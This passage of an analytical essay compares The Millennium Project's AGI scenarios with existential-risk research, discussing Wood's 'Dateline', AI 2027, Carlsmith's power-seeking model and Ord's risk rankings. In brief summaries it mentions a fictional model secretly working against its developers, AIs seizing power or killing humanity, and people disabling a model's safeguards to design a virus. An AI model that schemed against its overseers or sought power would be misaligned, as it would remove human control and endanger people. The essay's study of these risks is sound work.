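The Project sells the report, and its announcements don't describe the scenarios' plots. The fullest public account of a future by one of the authors is *Dateline* (Wood, 2024), a story of failure. Wood posted it seven weeks before the Project announced the drafts. He doesn't call it a Phase 3 scenario, but its subject and its end date, 1 January 2036, make it a likely early version.

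Wood starts with real events that he regards as ignored warnings, including the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which its North Korean creators couldn't control, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft, whose pilots couldn't override the flight software. In the invented events that follow, an anti-technology group disables an AI model's safeguards in 2028 and uses the model to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. A year later, a cult that takes advice from an AI avatar almost starts a nuclear war, which another country's AI system prevents at the last minute.

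Some developers decide they must build superintelligence before such groups do, and drop their remaining precautions. Meanwhile, the climate has suddenly become much worse, and countries fight over attempts to repair it. One side releases a new virus, the other side's malware sets off nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI systems, and everyone dies.

In this story, safety advocates get some of what the Project is asking for. Politicians sign pledges on independent licensing audits before release and on tamper-proof remote shutdown. The pledges fail because the politicians don't enforce them and because secretive developers, who have far more money, never join. Wood also blames experts for drawing a sharp line between narrow and general AI and giving separate groups responsibility for each. That criticism is awkward for the Project because its campaign depends on the same distinction.

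The other authors' public descriptions of the future are much shorter, and they may differ from what they wrote for Phase 3.

| Author | Turning point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cordeiro | The world avoids a nuclear conflict in Korea in 2032 | Japan has a robot prime minister in 2035 |
| Goertzel | AGI grows on open, decentralised infrastructure | Fewer international tensions and a better chance of beneficial superintelligence |
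| Glenn | Licensing and global governance either work before AGI reaches the internet or don't | A "self-actualization economy", or superintelligence beyond human control |

The first two rows come from Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025*, a report on a conference in Istanbul. Glenn's row comes from his contribution to Imagining the Digital Future's *Essays Part II*. The Project has announced Todorova's scenario without describing its starting point or ending.

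### Why these stories carry no probabilities

Planners use foresight scenarios to test decisions. They pick a few important uncertainties, write a consistent story for each combination of outcomes, and ask what people in each story would wish they had done earlier. A measure that helps in most of the stories is probably worth taking now. The World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils*, which recommends scenario planning for AGI, calls such measures "no-regrets actions".

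*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings.

The Project went further with its earlier scenarios about work in 2050, using them to develop advice. According to *The Millennium Project's AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, participants in 29 national workshops suggested responses to the problems in those scenarios, the team reduced the suggestions to 90 actions, and an international panel assessed the actions. The Project hasn't announced an equivalent process for Phase 3.

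Assigning probabilities would add little to such an exercise. A story with dozens of dated events will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so every scenario's probability would be close to zero. Planners would also be tempted to prepare only for the most likely scenario. A warning is most successful when it helps prevent what it describes, and Wood (2024), in *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, hoped that his stories would be "self-blocking prophecies".

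But readers will form an impression of likelihood anyway, and detail can distort it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that one group of professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone. The break alone must be at least as likely, because it includes every case in which an invasion comes first. Wood's cult and engineered virus likewise make his ending easier to imagine, although each extra event makes the whole story less likely.

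Existential-risk organisations use this kind of scenario too. In its 2022 worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute specified the outcome, a world that has had AGI for years without becoming a dystopia, and asked entrants to explain how it came about. Wood's (2022) entry, *Timeline to 2045*, attributed it to a global AGI safety project. This method, which futurists call backcasting, is good for finding out what would have to go right, but it cannot show how likely that is.

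### AI 2027, a story with dates to check

The best-known AI scenario from people concerned with existential risk is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research. The company has a system that programs better than any person by March 2027, and superintelligence by the end of the year. Between those dates, staff find evidence that their newest model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company continues, and the AI kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, and a small group of Americans ends up controlling a superintelligence.

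AI 2027 reads much like a foresight scenario, but its authors thought the main story was roughly what would happen. They also published separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and the speed of later progress, so critics could examine the calculations. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal showed that one of the growth curves produced early dates almost regardless of how capable current AI was. The authors accepted some of the criticisms, and at the end of the year they released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

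Some of the story's inputs can already be checked. Its leading company's public model of late 2025 needs 10^27 operations to train. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10^26. If other companies are similar, the authors greatly overestimated the computation such models would need. They may have been closer on the pace of progress. METR's time horizons have doubled roughly every four months since March 2025, close to the recent trend they had extended, although METR used harder tasks for its latest results.

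A reader of *AI 2027* can therefore check which parts were wrong and by how much, but Wood's scenario offers fewer chances to do this. In it, the UN holds a grand assembly called "AI: the people decide" in spring 2025, where national delegates' talk of justice and jobs crowds out any discussion of future AI. That assembly never took place, but Yoshua Bengio has complained of something similar on the UN Scientific Panel. Counting the scene as a hit or a miss would be unfair, because Wood was describing a way that governance could fail, not predicting a conference.

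*AI 2027* has the opposite weakness. People mostly remembered the year in the title, although Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when it came out. Once 2027 has passed, people may dismiss the warning along with the date. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends that governments pair scenarios with specific, quantified projections. This seems the best use of both, since governments could use the scenarios to decide what to prepare for and the projections to judge when to move faster.

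### Multiplying the steps

A risk model omits the story and includes only the events that a catastrophe requires. The standard example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He estimated the probability of six steps by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 65% |
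| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

People can use the model to find where they disagree. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy rejects the third figure, and someone who trusts governments to react in time rejects the fifth. They can also use it to test a policy roughly. If a licensing system halved the chance of the fourth step and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5.1% to about 2.6%. The Project has never published an estimate of this kind for its agency, so nobody can compare the agency's expected benefit with that of a pause or of more safety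 research.

However, the 5.1% result is much less precise than it looks. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could be confident that their estimate for any of these steps was accurate to within ten points. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

Long chains of steps can also make the final probability estimate too low. People tend to judge each step from today's standpoint. But if the first four steps have happened, then companies have already released dangerous systems that have done great damage, so the fifth step should look more likely than it does now. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

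The model also counts only disasters in which an AI system takes power from people, so its 5% estimate does not cover the total danger from AI. Wood's ending hardly fits the model, because people die in a war fought with AI-assisted weapons.

By 2025 Wood was using probabilities himself. His two-in-three estimate for a pause came from a branching diagram on his blog, dw2. He thought catastrophe was possible with or without a pause but much more likely without one, and he calculated a one-in-twelve chance that the world of 2045 would be relatively unchanged. He called the figures ballpark estimates.

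### One problem among fifteen, or the one that matters most?

In the State of the Future reports, AI is part of one of 15 Global Challenges that the Project considers equally important. Many existential-risk researchers rank dangers instead, by how much of humanity's future each could destroy. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known arguments for ranking them this way.

If humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Survivors of a disaster that killed 99% of people could rebuild, but extinction would prevent every later generation. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could therefore be worth more than a large improvement in present lives. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from unaligned AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in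 1,000 from climate change. By those estimates, unaligned AI is a hundred times as great an existential risk as climate change, though climate change may harm more people alive today.

A ranking helps a government or donor with limited money decide where to start, which the Project's list does not. Its main weakness is that the order depends on estimates like Carlsmith's and on a moral claim about future people that many reject. A person who thinks we have no duty to bring future generations into existence could accept all of Ord's probabilities and still rank clean water first.

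The case for the Project's approach is that global problems make each other worse. In Wood's scenario, humanity would have survived the climate, the cult or the race for superintelligence alone. A list of separate dangers could miss such combinations. Ord partly allows for them with the idea of a risk factor, such as a great-power war, which might not destroy humanity itself but would make other catastrophes more likely. A government could accept that idea and still decide that some links matter far more than others, which is inconsistent with treating all the problems as "equally important".

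The Project now seems to treat AGI as more important than the other problems it studies. In its August 2026 press release, it called AGI the "most consequential and complex issue humanity has ever faced". But it has kept its broader interests. Its next real-time Delphi, open in October 2026, asks how AGI could strengthen rather than weaken social coherence by 2035 (Wood, 2026, *AGI and Social Coherence*). Extinction researchers would probably give that question a lower priority, unless they thought divided societies would be worse at controlling AI.

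### Who should decide which risks matter?

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at existential-risk centres in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised their own field in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a small and unusual group had built much of the field on a "techno-utopian" view that humanity should use technology to create an enormous and flourishing future. Most people have never agreed to that goal, so a researcher who defines catastrophe as the loss of such a future is making a moral choice for everyone else.

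Cremer and Kemp wanted existential-risk research to separate the study of extinction from theories about the ideal future, include more kinds of people, and give the public a say in which risks are acceptable. They thought these changes would make the field fairer. They also expected them to make it more accurate, because people who share a background tend to share blind spots. They warned that fear of extinction could justify dangerous powers, such as worldwide surveillance.

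One reply is that wide participation helps more with values than with facts. Randomly chosen citizens can say how much risk they will accept for faster medical progress, but they can't easily judge whether a model will deceive its testers. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley offered a different answer in 2023, though not as a direct response, arguing that ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which counts only people alive today, already justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes. A measure that reduced the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Democracies could adopt such a measure without accepting any theory about the distant future.

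The Millennium Project shares much of Cremer and Kemp's view and warns against leaving the design of AGI governance to "a small circle of experts and powerful states". It runs Delphi surveys, asks its Nodes to hold local discussions, and uses Polis, an online tool in which people agree or disagree with short statements and can see where opinions divide. These methods bring in more countries and professions than most work on existential risk, but the participants are still mostly people the network already knows or people who chose to take part. A citizens' assembly with members drawn by lot would come closer to what Cremer and Kemp had in mind.

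Wood also warns about how calls for wider participation can be misused. In his story, developers who oppose regulation amplify the demand for more voices because it keeps attention away from future systems. One of the lessons he draws is to cherish diversity, but he shows how a broad meeting can produce an agenda that omits the most serious danger. Organisers could guard against this by reserving time for subjects that few participants would raise themselves.

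### Shared people, separate reading

The two communities have several prominent people in common. Jaan Tallinn, Stuart Russell and Bengio all appeared in Phase 1 and sat on Glenn's AGI Panel. Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also endorsed Glenn's 2025 book as "a comprehensive overview". Bengio publicly recommended *AI 2027*. Bostrom's connection is much weaker. The Project quoted his public remarks, including in its 2023 press release, but that doesn't show that he knows its work. Goertzel and Yudkowsky knew each other from the early days of AGI research, before the campaign began.

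The limited evidence on citation mostly shows people who use or support the Project's work also drawing on existential-risk research. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026) supports the call for a UN special session and cites books by Bostrom, Ord and Russell alongside the Project's work. It also reprints the Club of Rome's letter, which quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. London Futurists gave participants in a scenario workshop a reading list with material from the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Project (Meetup, *Creating and exploring AGI scenarios*). Nobody seems to have counted how often existential-risk researchers cite the Project, so the evidence doesn't show that they ignore it.

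The Millennium Project and existential-risk researchers are now studying closely related questions, but the Project may be overlooking relevant work by the other group. In the outline for its social coherence study, the Project says it found little in-depth research on the subject beyond unemployment, and it names only two studies, both its own, as foundations. *Gradual Disempowerment*, an existential-risk paper published by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in January 2025, examines how AI could slowly weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. The outline is undated and may be older than the paper.
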